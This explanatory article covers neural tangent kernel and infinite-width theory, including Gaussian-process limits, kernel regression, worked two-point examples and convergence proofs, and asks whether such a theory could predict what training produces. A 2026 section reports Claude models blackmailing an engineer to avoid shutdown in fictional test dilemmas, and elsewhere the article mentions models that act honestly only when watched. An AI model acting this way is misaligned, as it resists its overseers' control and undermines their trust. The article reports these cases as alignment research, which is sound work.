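# The Neural Tangent Kernel and Infinite-Width Theory as a Route to Analyzable Training

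## What did people hope a theory of training would do for AI safety?

Infinite-width theory is the mathematical study of neural networks, the adjustable functions behind most current AI, in the idealized case where their layers are infinitely wide. Some calculations that are intractable for ordinary networks become manageable in this case. The theory drew wide attention in 2018, when theorists showed that one such network learns according to an equation they could solve exactly, using a function they called the neural tangent kernel. A few researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their designers intend, followed this work with interest. If people could calculate the outcome of training, they might learn what kind of system it would produce before running it.

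### Networks, training and kernels

A neural network takes an input $x$, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns an output, such as a score for how likely the photograph is to show a cat. The output also depends on the network's parameters, a long list of adjustable numbers written $\theta$, so the whole network is a function $f(x,\theta)$. In the simplest useful design, a single hidden layer of $m$ neurons stands between input and output. Neuron number $j$ forms a weighted sum of the input values, using its own weights $w_j$, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$. The output is a second weighted sum, this time of the neurons' results:

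$$f(x,\theta)=\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x).$$

The number $m$ is the width of the layer. Deep networks stack several hidden layers, each feeding the next.

Training begins with random parameters and a set of examples that come with correct answers, called labels. The loss is a single number measuring how far the network's outputs are from the labels, for instance the total of the squared differences. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly makes the small change to the parameters that would lower the loss fastest. Each step replaces the parameters $\theta$ with $\theta-\eta\nabla L(\theta)$, where $L$ is the loss and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Engineers usually use stochastic gradient descent, which takes less computation per step because it estimates the direction from a small batch of examples.

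A low loss on the training examples does not guarantee good answers on new ones. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) illustrates this with a shopper who has tasted a few mangoes and wants to predict from colour and softness whether a new one is good. The training error of the shopper's rule is the share of the tasted mangoes that it gets wrong. The true risk is the probability that the rule misjudges a new mango. The shopper can only estimate the true risk, using the test error, which is the rule's error on mangoes not used to form it. Theorists call the difference between training error and true risk the generalization gap.

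The same shopper could use a method called kernel regression, which predicts from similar past cases. A kernel $k$ is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. Suppose the shopper has given a soft, ripe-coloured mango 9 points out of 10 and a hard green one 3 points. Each has similarity 1 to itself, and the two have similarity 0.5 to each other. Kernel regression predicts the score of any mango $x$ as

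$$f(x)=c_1\,k(x,x_1)+c_2\,k(x,x_2),$$

with $c_1$ and $c_2$ chosen so that the formula returns the right scores for the two known mangoes. That means solving $c_1+0.5c_2=9$ and $0.5c_1+c_2=3$, which gives $c_1=10$ and $c_2=-2$. A new mango with similarity 0.9 to the ripe one and 0.5 to the green one then gets $0.9\times10-0.5\times2=8$ points.

More examples add more equations, but the problem remains linear and its solution is easy to analyze. Kernel regression is equivalent to linear regression on a fixed set of features determined by the kernel. But the shopper has to choose the kernel beforehand. If it compares only colour and softness, more tasting won't reveal that smell was the better clue.

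### Why training looked beyond analysis

Before 2018, nothing this orderly seemed available for neural networks. One obstacle was that the loss of a network with hidden layers is not convex. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so walking downhill leads to the lowest point, and the loss halfway between two equally good sets of parameters is never higher than at either end. Swapping two hidden neurons in a well-trained network, together with their weights, gives new parameters that compute the same function and have the same loss. But averaging the old and new parameters makes the two neurons identical, so the network in effect loses one of them and the loss usually rises. On such a surface, gradient descent could in principle get stuck in a poor local minimum.

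Theorists had proved that training finds the best solution in special cases. *Every Local Minimum Value is the Global Minimum Value of Induced Model* (2019) lists the assumptions those proofs relied on, including linear neurons, inputs from a Gaussian distribution, a single hidden layer, and far more parameters than the task seems to need. Proofs of this kind need some such assumption because many of the optimization problems are NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. But the assumptions may not hold in many practical applications.

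Even where training succeeded, no good theory explained why the trained network worked on new data. Classical learning theory bounds the generalization gap by restricting the set of functions the learner could return. Roughly, the more flexible this set is, the more examples the learner needs before a small training error is good evidence of a small true risk. A neural network's flexibility grows with its number of weights, and modern networks often have many more weights than training examples. The classical bounds then become vacuous, meaning they allow any error at all.

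Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how serious this problem was. They trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, once with the true labels and once with random ones. A network with about 1.65 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the training images both times. It classified 86 to 89% of the test images correctly after training on true labels, depending on the settings, but only 9.78% after training on random labels, which is about the accuracy of guessing. Random labels lengthened training by only a small factor, and the networks could fit even images of pure noise.

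This experiment rules out explanations based only on architecture, size and training method. These were the same in both runs, so any bound that depends on them alone has to allow for a gap of about 90 percentage points between training and test accuracy, which makes it useless for the run with true labels. Zhang and colleagues found that regularizers, the penalties and other devices that engineers add to discourage overfitting, could not explain the network's success on true labels either. Regularizers helped somewhat, but the network reached about 86% test accuracy without them. Fitting the training data was also a poor guide to test accuracy. A plainer network of similar size fitted the true labels perfectly but classified only 52 to 53% of the test images correctly.

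### A modest hope and a larger one

Theorists naturally responded by looking for proofs that gradient descent converges to a good solution and that the solution generalizes. The lack of such proofs became a public argument in December 2017, when the Google researcher Ali Rahimi compared the field to alchemy in an award talk at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), a follow-up by the speakers, describes a growing gap between what researchers could do and what they understood. Rahimi was partly concerned about public safety. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes him as saying that alchemy was fine for photo-sharing services, but that he wanted systems that affect health care and civic debate to rest on "rigorous, reliable, verifiable knowledge".

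In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun rejected the comparison and pointed out that in the history of technology, working devices have nearly always come before the theory. Few theorists would have disputed that, and their own claims for what theory could add were measured. Zhang and colleagues, for example, thought that explaining generalization would make networks easier to interpret and might lead to more principled and reliable designs. In *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning*, Berner, Grohs and colleagues (2021) could still report only partial answers to why optimization succeeds, why large networks generalize, and what features they learn.

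Alignment researchers had the larger hope of predicting what a training process would produce. There are few written statements of this hope from 2018 to 2021. The fullest is a cautious survey of recent theory that one researcher wrote for an alignment audience in December 2019. The researcher judged that theorists had an arguably complete understanding of how networks start out and how they train in one particular infinite-width limit. This helped explain why gradient descent lowers the training loss, but it left largely open why the solutions work on new data. The kernels derived from the theory also usually performed worse than the networks they were meant to describe.

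The author said that none of this was directly useful for alignment yet. The aim was conceptual clarity, and tools for practitioners would come later. But the author believed that such research could be crucial in the long run. Neural networks might well make up part or all of a future general AI, and developers would then need to understand which solutions training favours, both to choose a class of models and to keep track of what those models had learned. The same understanding might strengthen existing methods for inspecting networks and making them robust. The author also argued that people who considered neural networks too insecure to build on should find out what makes them work so well before trying to design a safer replacement. Universities and companies were already making good progress on the theory, so the author advised alignment researchers to at least keep up with it and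 thought some might usefully contribute.

Another alignment researcher was less hopeful about the same line of work. This researcher thought it about as helpful as experiments on how networks generalize, but preferred to work on the alignment problem with existing knowledge. The problem seemed much the same to them for neural networks as for a random search through computer programs. The disagreement is about where the danger comes from. A theory of training would be central to alignment if the danger depends on which solutions gradient descent tends to find, but would matter only slightly if any powerful search for high-scoring programs would run into the same danger.

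### What a safety guarantee would have to cover

A proof that training reaches zero loss would leave most safety questions open. A guarantee relevant to safety would have to cover how the network behaves on inputs unlike the training data, which solution training finds among those that fit the data equally well, and what the network represents internally.

Classical guarantees do not extend to unfamiliar inputs. They assume that the training examples and all new cases come independently from the same unknown distribution, which Sterkenburg and colleagues describe as a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. A shopper who learned to judge mangoes in summer has no guarantee of judging a different variety correctly in winter, and the same is true of an AI system used in ways its developers did not foresee. One reader of the 2019 survey suggested that theoretical bounds could be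 most valuable in such cases, where a held-out test set is a poor guide. The survey's author doubted this, because the best bounds then available fail once the distribution shifts, and fixing them requires a further assumption about how quickly it shifts.

Countless functions fit any finite set of training examples but disagree on other inputs, so it matters which one a learner selects. Its tendency to select some over others is its inductive bias. An honest assistant and one that is honest only when it expects someone to check could give identical answers on every training example, and the training error would not distinguish them. A popular proposal is that training favours simple functions and that simple functions generalize. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this leaves a gap. Classical theorems connect good generalization to the simplicity of a whole class of functions, but no theorem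 connects it to the simplicity of an individual function within a very large class.

Knowing a network's internal representations, meaning which features of the input its hidden neurons respond to and how the network combines them, could expose a problem that no one had thought to test for. A theory that predicted the network's output on every possible input would in principle make looking inside unnecessary, but in practice nobody can list all the inputs that matter, let alone check them.

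### How developers find out in 2026

Such guarantees are still needed because developers learn how alignment training generalizes largely by running it and measuring the result. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop some of its Claude models from taking harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Training on about 10,000 examples of the model behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the model also reasoned openly about its values reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

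Training on conversations in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice was far more efficient. Three million tokens (fragments of words) of this advice achieved as much as roughly 85 million tokens of the direct training. Good test results also didn't reliably predict behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received direct training, blackmailed at a rate near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

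Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the advice works because it teaches ethical reasoning as well as correct answers, a hypothesis they offer to explain results they already had. They acknowledge that gaps in their understanding limit how well they can predict these techniques' effects in new settings, and they have no systematic evidence on how the techniques scale to larger models.

The outcome can also depend on what a model has learned beforehand. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, then applied the usual alignment training. Two models that received identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on the specification in the earlier documents. More than one set of values fit the alignment training, and the experimenters could influence which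 one a model learned. However, *Returning to ARC*, an essay on the state of alignment research, describes the available ways to control generalization as "very crude".

Experiment alone may go a long way. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents propose training methods, run them and keep what worked, for ten known faults including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on a held-out benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, public benchmarks already existed for these faults. Chen and colleagues contrast such faults with tasks that are hard to supervise, where flawed human judgment may let an error pass.

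The main long-term aim of Anthropic's interpretability team was once to fully understand the mechanisms inside neural networks. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is the need to anticipate how training will shape the alignment of future models. Another is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so developers may catch fewer problems by reading what a model writes.

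## How does infinite width make training solvable?

In a very wide network, many of the quantities that govern training are sums or averages over a huge number of neurons. Sums and averages of many random numbers follow simple laws, even though nobody can predict what a single neuron with random weights will compute. Theorists first applied these laws to the untrained network, and much later to how training changes it.

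### The network before training

Take the network with one hidden layer again, now with a factor in front of the sum:

$$f(x,\theta)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x).$$

Suppose we draw every weight independently from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. For a given input $x$, neuron $j$ then contributes the random number $a_j\sigma(w_j\cdot x)$. The $m$ contributions are independent and share a distribution, whose mean is zero because $a_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. If their variance is finite, the central limit theorem implies that their sum divided by $\sqrt m$ approaches a normal (or Gaussian) distribution as $m$ grows. The output of a wide network at $x$ is therefore close to Gaussian, even if $\sigma$ has a quite different shape.

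The factor $1/\sqrt m$ keeps the typical size of the output stable as the width $m$ grows. The variance of a sum of $m$ independent terms grows in proportion to $m$, so the output would grow without bound if there were no factor and shrink to zero if the factor were $1/m$. A parametrization is a rule for how initial weights, output multipliers and learning rates scale with width. The results in this section depend on the parametrization chosen here.

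The same argument works for several inputs at once. The outputs at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian in the limit, and a random function with this property is a Gaussian process. Two things determine it completely: its mean, which is zero here, and the covariance between the outputs at each pair of inputs,

$$\Sigma(x,x')=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(w\cdot x)\,\sigma(w\cdot x')\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over random weights $w$. This covariance is a kernel in the sense of the mango example. If most random neurons respond alike to $x$ and $x'$, then the untrained network tends to give the two inputs similar outputs. The limiting distribution over functions has the name neural network Gaussian process, or NNGP.

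The argument is much older than the modern theory of training. Neal (1994), in *Priors for Infinite Networks*, made it for Bayesian inference with a single hidden layer. Bayesian inference starts from a probability distribution over possible functions and narrows it down to those that agree with the data. A distribution over weights means little by itself, so Neal asked what distribution over functions it implies. With suitably scaled weights, that distribution reached a reasonable limit as the number of neurons grew, and Neal concluded that nobody needs to restrict the size of such a network to avoid overfitting. Williams (1996), in *Computing with Infinite Networks*, then worked out the covariance for two kinds of neuron, which Williams noted was missing from the earlier existence proof. The covariance made it possible to compute exact Bayesian predictions from $n$ examples in time proportional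 to $n^3$, so an infinite network could be easier to compute with than a finite one.

Deep networks took another two decades. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended the argument one layer at a time. If the sums entering one layer are Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma^{(l)}$, then the sums entering the next layer are Gaussian too, with covariance

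$$\Sigma^{(l+1)}(x,x')=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(u)\,\sigma(v)\big],$$

where $u$ and $v$ are Gaussian numbers whose variances and covariance come from $\Sigma^{(l)}$. (The full formula also has constants for the sizes of the weights and for bias terms.) A computer can repeat this step once per layer. Lee and colleagues let the layers become infinitely wide in succession, so that each layer receives input that is already exactly Gaussian.

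In practice, engineers widen all the layers together, and then the central limit theorem alone is not enough. At any finite width, the sums entering the second hidden layer are only approximately Gaussian, and the error might carry over into the limit of the next layer. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) proves that it does not. The proof covers any fixed number of hidden layers, which may widen at different rates, and any $\sigma$ that grows at most linearly, which includes all the usual choices. The paper also compares finite Bayesian networks with the corresponding Gaussian processes on six small datasets and finds close agreement on five.

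### An equation for the outputs

The NNGP describes random networks, and Bayesian inference is a different procedure from the gradient descent that engineers use. To describe gradient descent, it helps to follow the network's outputs and let the parameters drop out of view. Suppose there are $n$ training examples, with inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$, and take half the sum of squared errors as the loss:

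$$L(\theta)=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i,\theta)-y_i\big)^2.$$

As the steps of gradient descent become infinitely small, the path of the parameters becomes a smooth curve called gradient flow:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\nabla L(\theta).$$

The time $t$ corresponds to the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is a sum over the examples, in which each error multiplies the gradient of the corresponding output:

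$$\nabla L(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)\,\nabla f(x_i).$$

Here $\nabla f(x)$ is the list of derivatives of the output at $x$ with respect to every parameter. When the parameters move, the output at any input $x$ changes at the rate $\nabla f(x)\cdot d\theta/dt$. Putting the three formulas together gives

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt}=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}K(x,x_i)\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big),\qquad K(x,x')=\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x').$$

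Each training example $x_i$ changes the output at $x$ at a rate equal to the example's current error times $K(x,x_i)$. The kernel $K$ is large when the gradients at the two inputs point in similar directions, so a parameter change that raises one output also raises the other. For a finite network, $K$ is the empirical neural tangent kernel.

For the training inputs themselves, one can collect the outputs in a vector $f$, the labels in a vector $y$ and the kernel values in an $n\times n$ matrix, also written $K$. The equation becomes

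$$\frac{df}{dt}=-K(f-y).$$

*On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) proves it in this form by simple differentiation. The only approximation is the use of infinitely small steps, and the result holds for a network of any width.

For an ordinary network, the equation is correct but of little use for prediction, because $K$ is built from gradients that depend on the parameters. $K$ is therefore random when training starts and changes as the parameters move. Computing $K$ partway through training requires the parameters at that point, and the only general way to get them is to run the training.

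### Why the kernel becomes fixed

For the network with one hidden layer, it is easy to write out the kernel. The output's derivative with respect to $a_j$ is $\sigma(w_j\cdot x)/\sqrt m$, and its gradient with respect to $w_j$ is $a_j\sigma'(w_j\cdot x)\,x/\sqrt m$, where $\sigma'$ is the slope of $\sigma$. Multiplying the gradients at two inputs and adding up gives

$$K(x,x')=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sigma(w_j\cdot x)\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x')+(x\cdot x')\,\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j^2\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x)\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x').$$

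Both sums are averages over neurons. By the law of large numbers, an average of many independent random quantities approaches its expected value, so an infinitely wide network starts with the same kernel for every random draw of the weights. The average on the left, which comes from training the output weights, tends to the NNGP covariance $\Sigma(x,x')$. The other term comes from training the hidden weights.

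The kernel also stops changing during training, and a rough estimate shows why. Each derivative has size about $1/\sqrt m$, so over a fixed training time each weight moves by about $1/\sqrt m$. With 10,000 neurons, a weight of typical size 1 moves by about 0.01. The output's derivative with respect to that weight is also about 0.01, so the move changes the output by only about 0.0001. But 10,000 such changes in the same direction shift the output by about 1, which is enough to fit a label. Every term in the averages that make up $K$ changes by only about 1%, so $K$ barely changes. As $m$ grows, the change in the kernel goes to zero while the change in the output does not. For the same reason, what each hidden neuron responds to hardly changes, which later proved to be the main limitation of the theory.

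Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* and formalized this picture in two theorems for fully connected networks of any depth. First, as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the kernel at initialization converges to a fixed function that depends only on the network's depth, the choice of $\sigma$ and the variance of the initial weights. Second, in the same limit, the kernel stays equal to this function throughout any fixed period of training, provided that the errors driving the training remain bounded. With squared loss they do, because the total error never increases. The proofs take the layers to infinite width one after another, and the second theorem also assumes that $\sigma$ is smooth. Jacot and colleagues thought neither restriction was essential, and other theorists soon proved versions for large finite widths.

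For deep networks, the value of the fixed kernel $\Theta$ at any pair of inputs follows from a recursion much like the one for the NNGP:

$$\Theta^{(l+1)}=\Sigma^{(l+1)}+\dot\Sigma^{(l+1)}\cdot\Theta^{(l)},$$

where $\dot\Sigma$ is the same average as $\Sigma$ with the slope $\sigma'$ in place of $\sigma$. The term $\Sigma^{(l+1)}$ represents the learning done by the newest layer, and the product represents the learning done by all the layers below it.

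Jacot and colleagues also checked the kernels of finite-width networks. They trained networks with hidden layers of 500 or 10,000 neurons for 200 steps, starting from ten random initializations at each width. At width 500, the kernel varied visibly between initializations and grew during training, while at width 10,000 it varied less and stayed almost fixed.

In the most common simple case, one can write the kernel on a single line. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, passes positive sums through unchanged and returns zero for negative ones. It therefore has slope 1 when it is active and slope 0 otherwise. Arora and colleagues multiply the output of each ReLU layer by an extra factor of $\sqrt2$, which makes up for the signal lost in the inactive neurons. For a network with one hidden ReLU layer (a two-layer network, counting layers of weights) and two inputs of length 1 at an angle $\varphi$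 to each other, their formulas give

$$\Theta(x,x')=\frac{\sin\varphi+2(\pi-\varphi)\cos\varphi}{\pi}.$$

The expression $\pi-\varphi$ is proportional to the probability that a neuron with random weights is active on both inputs, which is $(\pi-\varphi)/2\pi$. Training a neuron's hidden weights on one input affects its output on the other only if the neuron is active on both. The kernel equals 2 when the inputs are identical, about 0.32 when they are at right angles and 0 when they are opposite.

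### The solution and its eigenmodes

Once $K$ is constant, the training equation is one of the easiest differential equations to solve. The error $f-y$ changes at a rate proportional to itself, like a cooling cup of coffee, except that a matrix takes the place of the single cooling rate. The solution is

$$f(t)=y+e^{-Kt}\big(f(0)-y\big).$$

The matrix exponential $e^{-Kt}$ is the series $I-Kt+\tfrac12(Kt)^2-\cdots$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The effect of the exponential is easier to see when the error is split into eigenmodes. An eigenmode is a vector $v$ of outputs across the training examples that $K$ only rescales, so $Kv=\lambda v$, where the number $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. Because $K$ is symmetric, every possible error is a sum of eigenmodes at right angles to each other. The part of the error along an eigenmode with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$, independently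 of the other parts.

If every eigenvalue is positive, every part of the error vanishes, so the network eventually fits all its training examples. Jacot and colleagues proved that the eigenvalues are positive for distinct inputs of length 1, as long as the network has at least one hidden layer and $\sigma$ is not a polynomial.

Modes can differ greatly in speed. For 512 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues computed the three largest eigenvalues as 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. (They use the average loss over the examples, which makes the eigenvalues smaller.) The error in the leading mode halves in about 15 units of time, and in the next two modes in about 640 and 890. The leading pattern is nearly constant across the images, so the network corrects the general level of its outputs long before it learns to tell digits apart. These differences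 in speed suggested an explanation for early stopping, the practice of ending training before the fit is perfect. Modes with small eigenvalues are typically noisier, and stopping early leaves them mostly unfitted. It is harder to say whether the fast modes are "simple" in any sense that matters to alignment.

Jacot and colleagues then tested the prediction by training networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on targets that differed from their initial output only by a multiple of the second MNIST mode. In the infinite-width limit, this difference should shrink without changing its pattern. Wider networks followed this prediction more closely. Unexpectedly, the narrower networks seemed to learn faster, which Jacot and colleagues attributed to the growth of the networks' kernels during training.

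The outputs on new inputs follow from the same equation, since the errors on the training examples are now known at every moment. Write $k(x)$ for the list of kernel values between a new input $x$ and the $n$ training inputs. Adding up all the pushes from time 0 to time $t$ gives

$$f_t(x)=f_0(x)+k(x)^{\top}K^{-1}\big(I-e^{-Kt}\big)\big(y-f(0)\big),$$

where $f_0(x)$ is the untrained network's output at $x$. After unlimited training the exponential disappears. The untrained network is random with mean zero, so averaging over random starts also removes $f_0(x)$ and $f(0)$, and what remains is

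$$f_\infty(x)=k(x)^{\top}K^{-1}y.$$

This is kernel regression, and the coefficients $c_1$ and $c_2$ in the mango example were the entries of $K^{-1}y$. The shopper had to choose the kernel, but here the architecture and initialization determine it. A single trained network deviates from the average by a Gaussian amount that depends on its random start and is zero on the training examples. Arora and colleagues make the deviation small everywhere by multiplying the network's output by a small constant, so that the output starts near zero.

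### A worked example with two training points

Suppose the training data consist of input A with label 1 and input B with label 0, and the kernel matrix is

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two-layer ReLU network has this matrix if A and B have length 1 and are about 57.5° apart. The 2s on the diagonal measure how strongly the error on an input corrects the output for that input. The 1s mean that the same error also shifts the output for the other input, half as strongly. Suppose both outputs start at 0, which is also their average starting value over random initializations.

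At the first instant the network makes no error on B and an error of $-1$ on A. The output on A starts to rise at a rate of 2, and the output on B rises at a rate of 1, although it was already correct. The later course depends on two modes. In the pattern $(1,1)$ the outputs on A and B move up or down together, and its eigenvalue is 3. In the pattern $(1,-1)$ they move apart, and its eigenvalue is 1. The labels contain equal amounts of each, since $(1,0)=\tfrac12(1,1)+\tfrac12(1,-1)$, and so

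$$f(t)=\tfrac12\big(1-e^{-3t}\big)\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}+\tfrac12\big(1-e^{-t}\big)\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

At $t=1$ the network has learned 95% of the common pattern ($1-e^{-3}$) but only 63% of the difference ($1-e^{-1}$). The output on A is half the sum of these numbers, about 0.79, and the output on B is half their difference, about 0.16. The average of the two outputs is already nearly correct, but the network is still learning to distinguish A from B.

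Now add an input C without a label, with kernel values 1.5 to A and 0.5 to B. In three or more dimensions, an input of length 1 about 35° from A and 80° from B has these values. Its output follows from the same two modes:

| Training time $t$ | Output on A (label 1) | Output on B (label 0) | Output on C (no label) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
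| 3 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| unlimited | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |

The output on B rises to about 0.19, then falls back toward 0 as the slower mode converges. Kernel regression gives the final value for C. The coefficients $K^{-1}y$ are $\tfrac23$ for A and $-\tfrac13$ for B, so the prediction is $1.5\times\tfrac23-0.5\times\tfrac13\approx0.83$. This is close to A's label of 1 because C resembles A much more than B. B's coefficient is negative because it has to cancel A's contribution to the output on B, where the label is 0.

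Ordinary gradient descent is just as easy to follow as gradient flow, which is an idealization. A step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the error in each mode by $1-\eta\lambda$. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step leaves 70% of the error in the common pattern and 90% in the difference. Ten steps correspond to $t=1$ and give outputs of 0.81 and 0.16, close to the 0.79 and 0.16 of gradient flow.

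The value 0.83 is an average over random initializations. For the two-layer ReLU network, the formulas also give the spread. After training on A and B, infinitely wide networks with different initializations would all output 1 on A and 0 on B, but their outputs on C would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.53. With only two training examples, much of the network's output on C still comes from its random initial function.

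Bayesian inference with the NNGP would give a different average prediction for C, about 0.98, because its kernel contains only the part that comes from the output weights. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) shows that gradient flow reproduces the Bayesian result if it trains only the output weights and leaves the hidden weights at their random values. When gradient flow trains all the weights, the resulting distribution of networks does not generally correspond to Bayesian inference in any probabilistic model.

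### The linearized network

Most of that 2019 paper concerns the parameters, which the training equation leaves out of view. Near its starting point $\theta_0$, any smooth function is almost a straight line, and the same goes for a network as a function of its parameters. The linearized network keeps only this straight-line part:

$$f^{\text{lin}}(x,\theta)=f(x,\theta_0)+\nabla f(x,\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

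The linearized model is still a complicated function of the input $x$, because the gradient $\nabla f(x,\theta_0)$ depends on $x$ through all the layers, but it is linear in the parameters. Training it amounts to linear regression on fixed features, one for each parameter. Each feature is the derivative of the original network's output with respect to that parameter, evaluated at $\theta_0$. Because the features are fixed, the kernel is constant at any width and the solution above holds exactly.

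The linearized network's squared loss is a quadratic function of the parameters and therefore convex. The real network's loss is not convex, but a very wide network can fit its data while each weight moves only slightly. Within that small neighbourhood the two losses are almost the same, so non-convexity poses little obstacle to training.

Lee and colleagues proved that a wide network and its linearized version stay close throughout training if the learning rate is below a threshold set by the eigenvalues of the kernel. The gap between their outputs shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt m$ as the width $m$ grows. Engineers usually give the weights smaller initial values instead of putting $1/\sqrt m$ in front of the sum, and the result still holds if they also reduce the learning rate in proportion to $1/m$.

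To test the formulas, Lee and colleagues trained 100 networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 neurons, on 128 examples. The mean and spread of the networks' outputs followed the predicted curves well throughout training. A single network with five hidden layers of 2,048 neurons, trained on 256 images, matched its linearized version similarly well. The kernel measured in that network at initialization predicted its training more accurately than the infinite-width kernel did. Wide networks and small datasets like these favour the theory, and Lee and colleagues report that the error grows with dataset size.

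### Calculating the outcome without a training run

By the end of 2019, a researcher could choose an architecture, a nonlinearity, a variance for the initial weights and a set of training data, and calculate what gradient descent would do to the infinitely wide network. The calculation gave the average output and its spread on any input, at any point in training or after infinitely long training. It required computing the kernel for every pair of examples and solving a system of linear equations. Such simple formulas exist only for squared loss. For cross-entropy, the loss engineers normally use for classification, the kernel is also fixed, but the equation that describes training is nonlinear and a computer has to solve it numerically.

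The kernel still had to be found for each architecture. The formulas above are for fully connected networks, but image classifiers usually have convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image. Arora and colleagues gave the first efficient exact algorithm for computing the kernels of convolutional networks, including some that people had thought infeasible to compute for large datasets. They ran it on all of CIFAR-10, whose 50,000 training images produce a kernel matrix with 2.5 billion entries.

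*Neural Tangents* (Novak, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) introduced a software library that automates the derivation of infinite-width kernels. Deriving a new kernel by hand could take experienced researchers weeks or months, and mistakes were easy to make. The library treats a network as a chain of simple operations and, for each supported operation on a layer, applies a matching operation to the kernel. A user can therefore get a network's infinite-width kernel by describing the network in a few lines of code.

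In one demonstration, Novak and colleagues trained 100 networks with hidden layers of 2,048 neurons on noisy samples of a sine curve. They separately calculated how the loss would change during training and what the final predictions would be for an infinitely wide network. The code specified a width of 2,048, but this calculation did not use it. The calculated results closely matched those of the trained networks, both in the loss over time and in the mean and spread of the predictions.

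## Which guarantees did the theory deliver?

Real networks have finite width, so it was unclear how much of the exact solution applied to them. Within half a year of Jacot and colleagues' paper, theorists proved that very wide finite networks also reach zero training error. Others used the kernel to bound errors on new data and, later, to certify predictions against tampering with the training set.

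### Why a very wide network fits its data

Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, studied a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. They set each output weight to +1 or −1 at random, left it there, and trained only the hidden weights on $n$ examples with squared loss. The slowest eigenmode sets the pace of training, so the key quantity is $\lambda_0$, the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel matrix for the training inputs. It is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel, which holds for most real datasets. Du and colleagues proved that if the width $m$ is large enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random initialization, gradient flow satisfies

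$$\|f(t)-y\|^2\le e^{-\lambda_0 t}\,\|f(0)-y\|^2.$$

The training error therefore falls exponentially to zero, even though the loss is not convex.

The proof has to resolve a circular dependency. The error falls quickly as long as the smallest eigenvalue of the network's own kernel stays well above zero. The eigenvalue stays there as long as the weights hardly move, and the weights hardly move as long as the error falls quickly. Du and colleagues quantify each of these dependencies.

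At initialization, the kernel matrix is an average over $m$ random neurons. Its smallest eigenvalue is at least $\tfrac34\lambda_0$ with high probability if $m$ is at least of order $n^2/\lambda_0^2$, up to a logarithmic factor.

The kernel changes during training only when neurons switch on or off, because the slope of a ReLU changes only then. A neuron can switch for a given input only if its weighted sum started closer to zero than the distance its weights have moved. If no neuron's weights move further than $R$, at most a fraction of about $0.8R$ of the neurons can switch for that input, on average. Du and colleagues showed that the kernel's smallest eigenvalue then stays above $\tfrac12\lambda_0$, provided $R$ is below a small multiple of $\delta\lambda_0/n^2$.

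While the eigenvalue stays above $\tfrac12\lambda_0$, the error shrinks exponentially, so the total distance that the weights travel is finite. For each neuron it is at most of order

$$\frac{\sqrt n\,\|f(0)-y\|}{\sqrt m\,\lambda_0}.$$

This distance shrinks as the network gets wider. Once $m$ is so large that it falls below $R$, the circle closes in the network's favour: the weights would have to travel further than $R$ to spoil the kernel, and they run out of error to correct before they get there. The squared error at the start is of order $n/\delta$, and solving for $m$ gives the condition

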